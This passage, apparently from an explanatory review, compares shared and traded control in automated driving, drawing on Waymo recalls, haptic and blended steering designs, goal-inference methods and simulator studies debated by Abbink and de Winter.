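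Police officers are harder still, because an officer's gesture can overrule the traffic lights and still applies after the officer lowers their arm. In May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer who was directing traffic. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car set off once the junction ahead looked clear, although the officer had not waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had not kept the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and says it knows of no other collision with this cause.

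The Uber software in Tempe had a related flaw. It discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. People also forget what they have just seen, but few drivers would forget a police officer because a lorry went past.

The Cruise car, the Waymo car at the junction and some of the cars at school buses all stopped correctly, but then moved off too soon. In one case in Austin, a Waymo car stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing. Detecting a reason to stop may be easier than knowing that the reason has gone, which a human driver who is unsure can check by leaning out and asking.

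If a passenger leaves a door open at the end of a trip, the car can't drive away until somebody closes it. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always yield may also step out in front of them, a misuse Abbink raises in the debate with de Winter. The claim that machines must deal with people therefore holds, and Waymo still handles school buses and hand signals badly. But its low rate of injuries to pedestrians shows that its cars can protect them in most traffic without a human driver.

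### When nobody planned for the situation

Hollnagel and Dekker make the most general case for keeping people involved. They argue that the job designers imagine always differs from the job people really do, and that systems mostly work because people adapt to the difference. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitoring system before each heart operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Taking away people's freedom to adapt would not remove the difference between the imagined job and the real one.

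The argument is persuasive for operating theatres, but it doesn't follow that somebody has to be ready to intervene at every moment. A driverless taxi can often stop and wait for a person's judgement, provided it recognises that it is in difficulty and can stop safely. When traffic lights went dark in San Francisco, the cars recognised that they were in difficulty and could often stop safely.

Roadworks on freeways are harder for driverless cars to handle. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The problem recurred in the autumn. Tiền Phong reports eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and three more on 9 November. The cars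 could continue at high speed after entering a closed lane, and nobody was at the wheel to notice the closure.

Remote assistance can't remedy this silent failure, because a car that doesn't detect a problem doesn't ask for help. In that respect the remote assistant is worse off than the driver of a Level 2 car, who can at least see the road. But a human driver would not necessarily have done better. The drunk Ford driver in Philadelphia also drove into a work zone, and there are no comparable figures for how often people enter closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

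California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in mid-November, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the US. The company was still working on a remedy when it announced a new recall on 20 November, The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall and a separate one for the police signals each covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars.

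Unforeseen cases still need human judgement, but in a driverless taxi service most of it doesn't have to come from someone ready to grab the wheel. Waymo's record is good evidence that not every car on city streets needs such a person, but the question is still open for freeways. Engineers and regulators ended the lane incidents by deciding that the cars should not be there, which took them more than a month.

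## How do a person and a machine control the same task at once?

In shared control, the person steers the whole time, and the machine steers too. Engineers combine their inputs in two main ways. In haptic shared control, both apply forces to the same wheel, pedal or stick. In blended control, software mixes the person's command with the machine's and sends the result to the vehicle.

De Winter and colleagues distinguish haptic from blended control by whether the control device is physically coupled to the vehicle. When a haptic steering wheel turns left, the car's front wheels turn with it. With blended control, a person can push a stick to the left while the vehicle goes straight.

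### Two forces on one wheel

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, describe one of the simplest haptic designs. The controller picks a point on the centre line some way ahead of the car, much as drivers do, and calculates the wheel angle that would take the car there. A motor then pushes the wheel towards this target angle:

machine torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

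The wheel behaves as if a spring of stiffness K were pulling it towards the target, which moves as the road bends.

Suppose K is 4 newton metres (N·m) per radian and the driver holds the wheel 0.5 radian, or about 29 degrees, from the target. The motor pushes with 2 N·m, so the driver has to hold 2 N·m against it. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that force is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour, and it doubles if K doubles.

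K therefore sets the machine's authority. At zero, the driver steers alone. At a low value, the driver feels the torque as a hint and can easily override it. If K is so high that nobody can hold the wheel against the motor, the machine controls the steering. A stiff wheel helps correct the driver's mistakes but makes the machine's mistakes harder to override. Griffiths and Gillespie compare this stiffness to how two people working on something together by hand can each show confidence by holding their course firmly.

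When the driver already has the wheel at the machine's target angle, the motor adds no force. The steering feels pleasantly normal, but it feels the same when the system is off. De Winter argues in his debate with Abbink that drivers can't tell from the forces alone whether the system is on.

When the driver and the machine disagree, the driver feels the motor push the steering wheel towards the machine's target, and can yield to the push or override it. To recognise the push, the driver has to know how the steering normally feels, because the tyres also pull the wheel back towards straight ahead. Griffiths and Gillespie suggest that the motor's torque may feel to a driver like ruts in the road guiding the front tyres.

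When the driver lets go, the wheel settles where the motor and the tyres balance. If the tyres pull with 2 N·m per radian and K is 4, the wheel settles at two-thirds of the target angle, because 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The car turns too little and drifts towards the outside of the bend. The controller's target angle grows as the car drifts, which limits how far it goes. This is consistent with a simulator experiment by Mulder and colleagues, cited in the debate, in which a car with fairly weak guidance and no hands on the wheel kept its lane poorly but stayed on the road.

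The controller can only guide the car around what it detects. Griffiths and Gillespie placed cylinders along the centre line of a simulated road and gave the controller no information about them, so the motor pulled the car towards every one. Their 11 drivers kept closer to the line between cylinders with the motor's help, but in two of the three conditions they hit significantly more cylinders.

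### Mixing two commands

Blended control replaces the contest of forces with a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) showed that many earlier ways of helping people operate robots fit this formula, including designs that switch abruptly between the person and the machine, where α jumps from 0 to 1.

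Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle that it could pass on either side. If the person steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right, the average is zero, and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

| Machine's share (α) | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steers 10° left |
| 0.3 | Steers 4° left |
| 0.5 | Goes straight at the obstacle |
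| 0.7 | Steers 4° right |
| 1 | Steers 10° right |

If the vehicle needs at least 8 degrees to clear the obstacle, α must be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Any value in between causes a crash that either the person or the machine could have avoided alone.

A haptic wheel can also settle between the driver's angle and the machine's. Griffiths and Gillespie model the skin of the driver's hands as a spring. If we treat the arms the same way, with stiffness H, and ignore the tyres, the wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles, and the machine's share is K/(K + H). With K at 4 and arms of equal stiffness, the car goes straight at the obstacle. But the driver feels the motor pushing the other way and can tense their arms in response. If their stiffness triples to 12, the machine's share falls to a quarter. The driver can also push further until the wheel reaches the angle needed. A person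 using a blended stick doesn't feel this opposition through the hand unless the designer adds it, so they have to notice from the vehicle's motion that it isn't doing what they asked.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can't leave a user permanently stuck, except in some contrived cases. In the main one, the machine directly opposes every command the person gives, and α always has exactly the value that cancels it. In the obstacle example, the person can break the deadlock by steering 20 degrees left instead of 10, which produces a turn of 5 degrees left. The proof is reassuring for a robot arm, which can stay where it is while the user tries something else, but a person in a vehicle approaching an obstacle may not have time for a second attempt.

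### Inferring the person's goal

Averaging does little harm when both commands follow the same plan. If a person steers 10 degrees left and a machine steers 12 degrees left, the result is about 11 degrees. The software can therefore try to infer the person's goal and plan for it too. Dragan and Srinivasa developed this approach for a robot arm whose user wants to pick up one of several objects.

The simplest method is to assume that the person wants the nearest object, but this ignores where the hand came from. A better method uses the whole movement and assumes that people usually take efficient paths. For each object, the software adds the cost of the path so far to the cheapest way of finishing it, then subtracts the cheapest path from the start. What remains is the detour the person would have made if that object were the goal:

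probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × e^(−detour)

The prior probability is how likely the goal was before the person moved.

Suppose a glass stands 40 cm from the hand's starting point and a bottle 60 cm from it. The hand has moved 30 cm and is now 25 cm from the glass and 31 cm from the bottle. This path is a detour of 30 + 25 − 40 = 15 cm for someone who wants the glass, but only 1 cm for someone who wants the bottle. If each 10 cm of detour makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, and both objects were equally likely at the start, the bottle now has a probability of about 80%, although the glass is nearer.

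The software then plans a path to the likeliest goal and decides how strongly to help. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on confidence, a number that estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. One of their measures is

confidence = 1 − d/D, or 0 if the goal is further away than D

where d is the distance to the predicted goal. If D is 50 cm, confidence is 0.38 when the bottle is 31 cm away and 0.8 when it is 10 cm away. A "timid" design raises α with confidence but stops short of full control. An "aggressive" one takes full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

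The vehicle's two goals would be "pass on the left" and "pass on the right". While the person's intention is unclear, α stays near zero and the person steers alone. Once the person begins to steer left, the software also plans a path to the left, so raising α no longer brings the vehicle closer to the obstacle.

### When the inference fails

The distance measure can give high confidence to a wrong guess. If the hand passes close to the glass on its way to the bottle and the software has picked the glass, α rises just when the person needs it to fall. Using the goal's probability as the confidence measure avoids this error, but it depends on a good model of how people move. Dragan and Srinivasa found that some users moved the robot's arm one joint at a time, which made the task easier for them but meant the arm didn't follow an efficient path to any goal.

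The person's target is also hard to infer when objects are in a line. If the glass stands directly between the hand and the bottle, a straight movement fits both equally well, and a slight wobble makes the bottle seem the more likely target even if the person wants the glass.

The person may also want something that isn't on the software's list. Probabilities over two known goals must add up to 1, so one of them gets at least half, even when the person wants neither. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) point out that assistance then hinders the person. In their method, the robot checks whether any known goal explains the person's input well enough and gives control back if none does. It can then observe the person doing the new task unaided and add that task to the list.

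People can correct a wrong guess by the software. Dragan and Srinivasa observed that when a robot heads for the wrong object, people quickly move against it, which lowers the software's confidence and gives them back control. But they have to notice the error first. In the researchers' trial with eight people, some followed the arm's motion without realising that they were not in control. This did no harm because the arm was going where they wanted. If the guess had been slightly wrong, the software could have treated their following as agreement.

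### Who gets how much authority, and when

The rule that sets K or α, called arbitration, determines how much authority each party has at each moment. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in its own prediction, its confidence in the user, and the particular person. Someone who finds a task hard may welcome help that an expert would find intrusive.

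Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project lets users change the rule for sharing control. In an exploratory study, people with and without spinal cord injuries described in words how they wanted the system to share control with them. Letting users choose accommodates differences between them that a designer can't foresee, but the arrangement a person prefers is not necessarily the safest for them.

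Arbitration can also change over time, so that drivers regain the steering gradually after a period of automated driving. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested this with 16 people in a simulator. One version gave drivers full control of the steering immediately. The others kept some assistance on for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, either a strong torque towards the lane centre or a correction for leaving the lane. Two of these versions then resisted a lane change if a car was in the blind spot.

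Drivers pushed harder against the strong guidance when they had started the handover themselves. The same torque can evidently help a driver who has just received a takeover request but hinder one who has already decided to steer. An arbitration rule based only on elapsed time would treat both drivers the same way.

Rules that adjust authority automatically also make the machine less predictable. A driver who has learned how firmly to push against the wheel may push too hard when K drops, or not hard enough when it rises. This is a mild form of the problem on Air France 447, where the computers changed what a stick movement did while the pilots were busy with something else.

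### The horse and the rider

Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, suggest that sharing control with a machine should feel more like riding a horse than a bicycle. A cyclist in a crowded park has to stop whenever he needs to read his map. A mounted policeman can turn his attention elsewhere without stopping, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can still feel what the horse is doing through the saddle and the reins.

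A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct the horse closely, or hold them loosely and let it find its own way. Flemisch and colleagues would start with a control stick that pushes back against the hand, and suggest a firm grip could signal that the person wants to take the lead. If the vehicle's software could not find a safe path, it would slow the vehicle and try to involve the person again. If the person were incapacitated, it would carry out what we now call a minimal risk manoeuvre.

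Flemisch and colleagues propose a design in which the pilot and the automation are both in physical contact with the controls, so each can resist the other a little before anything drastic happens. They contrast this with airliners of the time, in which either the pilot or the automation controlled a given axis, and a disagreement between them was hard to see until one overrode the other. The sticks in some aircraft gave pilots feedback only about their own movements.

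De Winter objects that riding a horse is difficult and dangerous, and that the metaphor doesn't suggest how to build such a machine. The objection about danger is weaker, because the NASA report explicitly rules out a temperamental vehicle and warns that riders need training and vigilance. But the report leaves major design questions open, including whether loose and tight reins should be separate modes or the ends of a continuous scale.

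A rider on a loose rein who is reading a map isn't looking out for hazards, even if he can feel the horse clearly. The loose rein, like traded control, is therefore safe only if the machine detects hazards by itself. Drivers are also unlikely to spend as long learning to use a car's steering assistance as riders spend learning to ride.

Flemisch later included the horse metaphor in a wider framework called cooperative control. Flemisch (2008) places different kinds of assistance on a spectrum from fully manual to fully automated driving. The framework covers shared control, traded control and the arbitration between them, so the level of automation can change during a single trip.

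Later work by Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch also separates the layers at which automation can work. On the motorway, choosing the exit is navigation, deciding to change lanes before the roadworks is guidance, and turning the wheel is control. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes two prototypes in which the driver and the car cooperate at different layers. With Conduct-by-Wire, the driver selects a manoeuvre such as a lane change and the car carries it out. With H-Mode, named after the horse, they also steer together, through forces the driver can feel.

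Only H-Mode clearly fits the strict definition of shared control. A driver who selects a lane change and lets the car steer has delegated the steering, even if they cooperated on the plan.

### What continuous contact is supposed to achieve

Abbink's case for haptic shared control in the debate amounts to a prediction about two groups of people using the same sensors and software. One group stays in continuous contact with the automation, while the other supervises it and takes over when necessary. Abbink predicts that the first group will be more aware of what the automation is doing, keep more of the skill they need to work without it, and correct its mistakes sooner. Each of these three effects could occur without the others.

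Supporters argue that shared control keeps drivers aware because they can continuously feel through the wheel where the machine is steering. But the torque on the haptic wheel depends on the difference between the target angle and the actual angle, so a driver who lets the wheel turn to the target feels almost no resistance, even if the target is wrong. The driver may feel the wheel move, but can only recognise the movement as a mistake by knowing where the car ought to go. Petermeijer, who moderates the debate, finds it plausible that physical contact keeps drivers engaged, but says there is little evidence for it. Drivers who use such a system for a long time could stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel.

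Shared control could either preserve a driver's skill or erode it. A driver who keeps steering gets more practice than one who only watches. But de Winter cites research which found that physical guidance doesn't help people learn movements and may even hinder them. A driver with a stiff wheel may mostly be practising how to follow it. Nobody has shown whether shared control would erode skill more or less than traded control does.

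Quick correction has the simplest mechanism. The driver's hands are already on the wheel, and Abbink adds that continuous contact uses fast reflexes like those people rely on when walking or cycling. The driver still has to notice the hazard and realise that the car isn't dealing with it. In the track experiment by Victor and colleagues, having their hands on the wheel was not enough for some drivers, but they were supervising a car that steered itself, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if they had been steering with it.

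De Winter and colleagues recommend comparing shared and traded control using the same automation, because a better algorithm could otherwise make either one look superior. It would also help to include drivers who rest their hands on the wheel while the car steers itself. If they corrected mistakes as quickly as drivers who shared control, the advantage would come from having their hands on the wheel rather than from the exchange of forces. To test the effect on skill, researchers would have to let people use each system for months and then have them drive without it.

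## Do drivers do better sharing control than taking it back?

Most experiments on haptic shared control compare it with ordinary driving, not with automation that hands control back to the driver. A driver who keeps to the lane better with guiding forces than without them might do better still in a car that steers itself and returns control when necessary. De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that directly compare sharing control with trading it. Which works better depends heavily on whether the automation is working at the time.

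### When the automation fails silently

A simulator experiment that Flemisch and colleagues published in 2008 is often cited in favour of shared control. The automation failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the drivers to steer alone. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while everyone whose car had been steering itself ran off the road.

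De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure right before a curve, with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits, is an unlikely combination. That is a fair point about how often such crashes would happen, but the experiment tests what people do once the failure has occurred. Its result makes sense because a driver who is already doing part of the steering has less to take over when the machine stops steering.

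Koerten (2021), in *Dissipating phantom traffic jams with haptic shared control for longitudinal vehicle motion*, tested a silent failure affecting the pedals instead of the steering wheel. In a simulator, 24 people drove with 20 other cars round a small ring road, where stop-and-go jams form easily. Software calculated the speed that would smooth out the traffic. In one session, it worked both pedals while the person steered. In another, it only made the accelerator stiffer or softer, so that drivers could feel when to ease off. Eight minutes into both sessions, the software received a false reading that the car ahead was 1,000 metres away. Drivers also did a session with ordinary pedals and no failure.

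| | Ordinary pedals | Haptic accelerator | Automated pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in which the jam never cleared | 9 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Collisions after the silent failure | Not tested | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The haptic pedal kept much of the automation's benefit in clearing jams, although it got no more cars round the ring per minute than ordinary driving. The difference in collisions could be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.07 is just above the usual limit of 0.05. The smallest gap to the car ahead was clearly larger with the haptic pedal. However, drivers using the pedal had chosen their own following distance, while the automation held a steady 6.5 metres, so they may have had more room when the fault began.

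The fault also did less to them. It pushed the automated accelerator down, whereas it only made the haptic one easier to press.

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the boss?*, compared more arrangements, though with only 11 people. They used a simulated course with obstacles to test how well each arrangement handled mistakes by the driver and by the automation. A car that drove itself until the person pressed a button did worst when the automation made mistakes, while one that left the person driving until it predicted a collision did worst when the person made them. Haptic shared control did best overall.

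However, drivers who shared control in these ways also hit a few obstacles when neither they nor the automation had made a mistake. This can happen when both have a good plan but try to pass the obstacle on different sides.

### Giving the steering back gradually

A car can also share control briefly, during the first seconds after a takeover request. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, point out that drivers may steer unsteadily after a handover even if they were watching the road. In their simulator experiments, drivers steered significantly more smoothly when the car transferred control through guiding forces on the wheel.

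How much the forces help depends on the alternative. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, describes a later experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda. Lane keeping was steadier with gradual transfer than when the car stopped steering as soon as it issued the request, but gradual transfer had no significant advantage over a car that kept steering until the driver intervened. Since UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to keep driving after the request, the car that kept steering is the fairer comparison.

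Van Dintel made that comparison too, in a simulator with a moving base. While the car drove itself at 100 km/h, 30 people played Angry Birds on a screen beside them. Every 1.5 to 2 minutes, a stationary car appeared ahead, and the driver had 5 or 7 seconds to take over and change lanes. Each person did ten takeovers with full control of the steering from the moment they intervened, and ten with forces that kept guiding them. Once the driver began to change lanes, these forces steered the car along a path that always took four seconds to complete.

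With the guiding forces, drivers followed a more consistent path and swerved less sharply. They also moved out of the stationary car's path earlier, but passed it with less room at the side, probably because the guided lane change took four seconds. When drivers had 5 seconds and used an average of 1.98 of them to take over, only about three remained, so the guidance was still leading them between lanes as they drew level with the car. Drivers who wanted to change lanes faster had to push against the guidance, and the opposing forces were larger in these urgent takeovers than in the 7-second ones.

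In *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2020), drivers turned the wheel more slowly with the forces of shared control than with traded control, but they did not rate the two systems differently.

Drivers hit the stationary car four times without the guiding forces and once with them, but this difference probably isn't evidence for shared control. In all five cases the driver reacted too late, and the guidance started only when the driver intervened, so it had little or no chance to help. A logging error also affected 45 of the 150 takeovers without forces that should have had a 7-second budget. The request came two seconds late, so van Dintel had to count them as 5-second takeovers.

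A more basic difficulty with guiding a driver through a takeover is that the car needs a reliable path to guide them along. If it detects that the next lane is free and can plan a path into it, it could often change lanes by itself. But a car that requested the takeover because it couldn't interpret the road has no reliable path to offer.

*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, has the same difficulty. It tested a system that gave equal weight to the driver's commands and the machine's, instead of using forces. In a simulator, 32 drivers followed a car along a city street. The automation handed over, and the car ahead braked as hard as it could, either at the same moment or one second later. Software that copied a drive recorded by an experienced driver kept half of the control, even where the handover was supposed to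 represent something like a sensor failure. In a real car with a failed sensor, the software's commands might be wrong.

On average, drivers kept a larger margin before a collision with blended control than when they took over completely, although they tended to brake later. In the more urgent event, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds of margin, five stayed about the same and one did worse. But Zhou and colleagues also report that several drivers using blended control crashed in that event. Safety depends on the worst cases, which can remain bad even when the average improves.

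In the experiment by Maggi and colleagues that left steering assistance on for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, drivers then had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in the blind spot. They crashed half as often after 15 seconds as after 2. This doesn't clearly support a long, gradual handover, because the three intervals also applied to the version in which drivers steered alone from the start, so the extra time may have helped by itself. The simulator also had only one screen, which made it hard for drivers to check the blind spot before changing lanes.

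The gradual handover also had a drawback. When the car had started the handover and then kept steering strongly for a while, half of the drivers wandered more in their lane later. Maggi and colleagues suspect that these drivers thought the car was still in charge, left the driving to it, and then struggled once they were alone. A sudden handover is rougher, but the driver knows who is steering.

### Small gains in ordinary driving

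When nothing goes wrong, guiding forces help drivers stay slightly closer to the middle of the lane. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2012 simulator experiment by Mulder and colleagues, in which drivers with haptic guidance strayed less from their lane in mild curves than drivers without it, and less than the guidance did with nobody holding the wheel. Abbink concludes that driver and machine together do better than either alone. But this guidance was weak by design. In the same experiment, guidance so strong that drivers could hardly override it also did better than unaided drivers, so de Winter asks why a car should involve the driver at all if precise lane keeping is the goal.

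In a 2017 experiment by Melman and colleagues on a narrow simulated road, guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 cm to 7.4 cm. Petermeijer and colleagues had earlier found a larger reduction on a wider road, from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm depending on the type of guidance. The evidence is even weaker for following another car. De Winter and colleagues found in 2008 that drivers kept a slightly less steady time gap with a haptic accelerator than without one. De Winter also cites a 2008 experiment by Mulder and colleagues as showing a modest improvement, but the figures printed in the debate are a variation of 0.23 with the haptic pedal and 0.20 without it, which would mean that drivers did worse.

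Melman's drivers also drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, where people use a safety feature in a way its designers didn't intend and so lose some of the benefit. Ships, for instance, travelled faster once they had radar. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra 7.6 km/h increases it by about 15%, from 54 metres to 62 in an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

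A 1.3 cm improvement in lane position seems too small to justify eight more metres of stopping distance. Melman and colleagues found that drivers stopped speeding up when the guiding forces faded as the car went above a set speed. De Winter replies that a speed limiter would prevent the speeding up more directly. But traded control has the same problem. In a 1998 experiment by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, also in a simulator, people drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.

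Supporters of shared control want the driver to be engaged when the automation makes a mistake. They don't promise better lane keeping, so none of this refutes their case. But the guidance adds so little in common situations that it must be justified by its benefit in rare ones.

### Emergency steering

Sharing control does badly in an emergency that leaves time for only one quick swerve. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, used a simulator to study cars that automatically steer around an obstacle, in this case a pedestrian. One version of the car disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre, so the driver could not steer. In the others, the wheel stayed connected and guided the driver with strong or weak forces. The researchers programmed the automation to avoid the pedestrian, to steer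 into oncoming traffic or to do nothing.

When the automation steered correctly, the car with the disconnected wheel never crashed, but drivers who shared control sometimes did, because the car still needed the right input from them. When the automation steered wrongly or did nothing, drivers who shared control crashed less often than the car on its own. The safer arrangement therefore depends on how often the automation is right.

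De Winter combined these results into an estimate for 1,000 emergencies. It uses three quantities: *r*, the share of emergencies in which the automation steers correctly; *c*, the share of those cases that still end in a collision; and *h*, the share of harmful interventions that end in a collision.

expected collisions = 1,000 × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *h*]

For the automation alone, *c* is 0 and *h* is 1. If it steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and harmfully in 1%, it would have 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. De Winter's figures for shared control are 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

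Since *h* must lie between 0 and 1, these totals imply that *c* is between 4.5% and 5.6% for strong guidance and between 22% and 23% for weak guidance. De Winter adds that automation would still have fewer crashes than shared control if it were right only 75% of the time. For that to be true, *h* must be at least 86% with strong guidance and at least 32% with weak guidance. The next table applies these limits to other levels of reliability.

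| Emergencies in which the automation steers correctly | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 46 to 48 | 221 to 227 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 95% | 50 | 88 to 93 | 232 to 259 |
| 90% | 100 | 128 to 141 | 236 to 298 |
| 75% | 250 | 250 to 284 | 250 to 415 |

More reliable automation hardly helps the drivers who share control. At 99.9% reliability, those with strong guidance would still have about 47 collisions, nearly all while the automation was steering correctly. Even if they corrected every harmful intervention (*h* = 0), the automation alone would have fewer collisions once it was right more than about 95% of the time.

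Strong guidance looks like a bad compromise. Drivers could not prevent a collision in at least 86% of the harmful cases, so strong guidance is nearly as hard to correct as full automation, yet it still lets drivers spoil a good manoeuvre. With weak guidance, drivers may be able to correct as many as two-thirds of the harmful interventions, but they get too little help from the correct ones.

### How far to trust the estimate

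The researchers programmed in the assumption that correct automation has zero collisions, and this depends on the steering wheel being disconnected. Only a car with steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, can ignore the driver like this. In most cars the wheel would turn by itself in the driver's hands, and a startled driver may well hold on to it. De Winter acknowledges this in a note, quoting Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding in *Who's the boss?* that people were often unwilling to let go and give up their authority.

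A little resistance from drivers could change the result. At 99% reliability, automation alone has 45 fewer collisions than strong guidance, out of 990 correct manoeuvres. If drivers gripping the wheel spoiled 4.5% of those manoeuvres, the advantage would disappear. This is unsurprising, because automatic steering through a wheel that the driver is holding is very similar to strong guidance.

The estimate also covers only emergencies. A car spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, where it might swerve for a pedestrian who isn't there. If it made *F* harmful false swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies, automation with a disconnected wheel would have 10 + *F* collisions, assuming each false swerve ended as badly as in the experiment. A driver with no automatic steering would have none of the extra *F* collisions. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues therefore also examined whether drivers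 could cope with false activations and override them when they tested automatic emergency steering in two simulator studies and one on a test track.

Other assumptions matter less. De Winter counts every failure as a swerve into oncoming traffic, though a real system might more often do nothing. At 99% reliability, this assumption affects only 10 of the 1,000 cases.

The calculation is a good argument against relying on the driver's help once hardly any time is left. It has little bearing on the hours of normal driving before that, when Abbink wants people to share control.

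### The debate between Abbink and de Winter

Abbink and de Winter, colleagues at Delft University of Technology, argued about shared control in front of their students for about ten years before they published the debate. Because each was arguing one side, they sound further apart than they are. Abbink accepts that traded control is better once a carmaker takes responsibility for the driving, but he objects to it in cars where the driver must be ready to intervene at any time and gets the blame if they don't.

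Their disagreement about aviation shows that they sometimes don't address each other's arguments. Abbink argues that traded control works there because airlines select and train their pilots, put two of them in the cockpit, and give them checklists and help from air traffic control. Pilots also usually have more time to react than drivers. De Winter answers that airlines automated flying because holding a precise course by hand over long distances is impractical, and because automation saves fuel. Driving is more dangerous, he says, and people die for banal reasons such as distraction, so automation has more to offer on the road. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how an untrained driver would manage a handover that trained pilots find hard.

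De Winter's argument about the progress of driverless cars is stronger than Abbink's. Abbink wrote in 2022 that these cars were still far from working always and everywhere, and that only test drivers' interventions kept them safe outside designated areas. De Winter pointed to Waymo, whose driverless taxis have since built up a strong safety record on city streets. However, Waymo's record doesn't apply to privately owned Level 2 cars, which still depend on their drivers throughout.

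They also interpret the crash record differently. Abbink says carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology on US roads in less than a year, and he expects more as these cars become common. De Winter says serious crashes are rare and that other factors contributed to them, such as a truck that failed to give way or a damaged crash barrier. He expects engineers to learn from each crash, as they have in aviation. Neither gives the distance driven, which is needed to judge whether 400 crashes is a lot.

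They also disagree about who is to blame for crashes. De Winter argues that human error causes most of the world's roughly 1.35 million road deaths a year, so there is a moral duty to automate where possible. Petermeijer replies that the law holds the driver responsible as long as the car works as designed, so such statistics partly reflect whom the law blames. Abbink cites a study by Beckers and colleagues in which people blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash after the automation suddenly failed. He argues that drivers can be held responsible for failures that the system's design made likely.

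Abbink and de Winter disagree most sharply about emergency systems. Abbink leaves automatic braking and steering out of the comparison because they act beyond the limits of human control. De Winter accuses him of using that definition to exclude a counterexample. De Winter has a point about emergency steering, since drivers with only weak guidance avoided a collision in about 77% of the cases where the automation steered correctly, so the manoeuvre isn't obviously beyond them. But Abbink is right that these systems don't encourage drivers to stop watching the road. A car could also combine guiding forces in normal driving with automatic steering at the last moment, though engineers would still have to work out how to move from one to the other.

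Drivers may find the forces annoying. De Winter describes a driver who wants to stay in the lane while the car steers to overtake, or the reverse, so each pushes against the other. Software that infers the driver's intention will sometimes be wrong. He cites a 2017 study by Kidd and colleagues in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers together with the driver, also needs status lights and reminders to hold the wheel. One study found that driving with it was more demanding than driving without assistance.

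Abbink answers that drivers can correct a shared system without switching it off, and that a car could learn from those corrections and change its path next time.

Petermeijer and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2022, comparing traded and shared control on a test track with the same control algorithm. The car followed a path that took it uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With shared control, they could steer further away while it stayed on, but the wheel pushed back. The drivers preferred shared control, at least for this one manoeuvre, which was set up so that the automation needed correcting. Petermeijer expects both arrangements to be annoying in daily use.

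For his part, Petermeijer thinks the better choice depends mainly on how complex the road is.

### What an hour in a simulator leaves out

Overreliance grows with experience, so an hour-long experiment could miss much of it, whether drivers share control or take it back. Van Dintel's drivers had to avoid a stationary car about every two minutes, and many had never used driver assistance before. Koerten's silent failure came after eight minutes of driving. The driver in the San Antonio crash, by contrast, had owned his car for almost 12,000 miles.

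Experiments of this size also miss rare problems. Suppose the guiding forces caused a crash in one out of 1,000 takeovers, by pushing the car the wrong way or resisting the driver. The chance of seeing even one such crash in van Dintel's 300 takeovers with the forces would be about 26%. A carmaker that sold the system in large numbers would see such crashes regularly.

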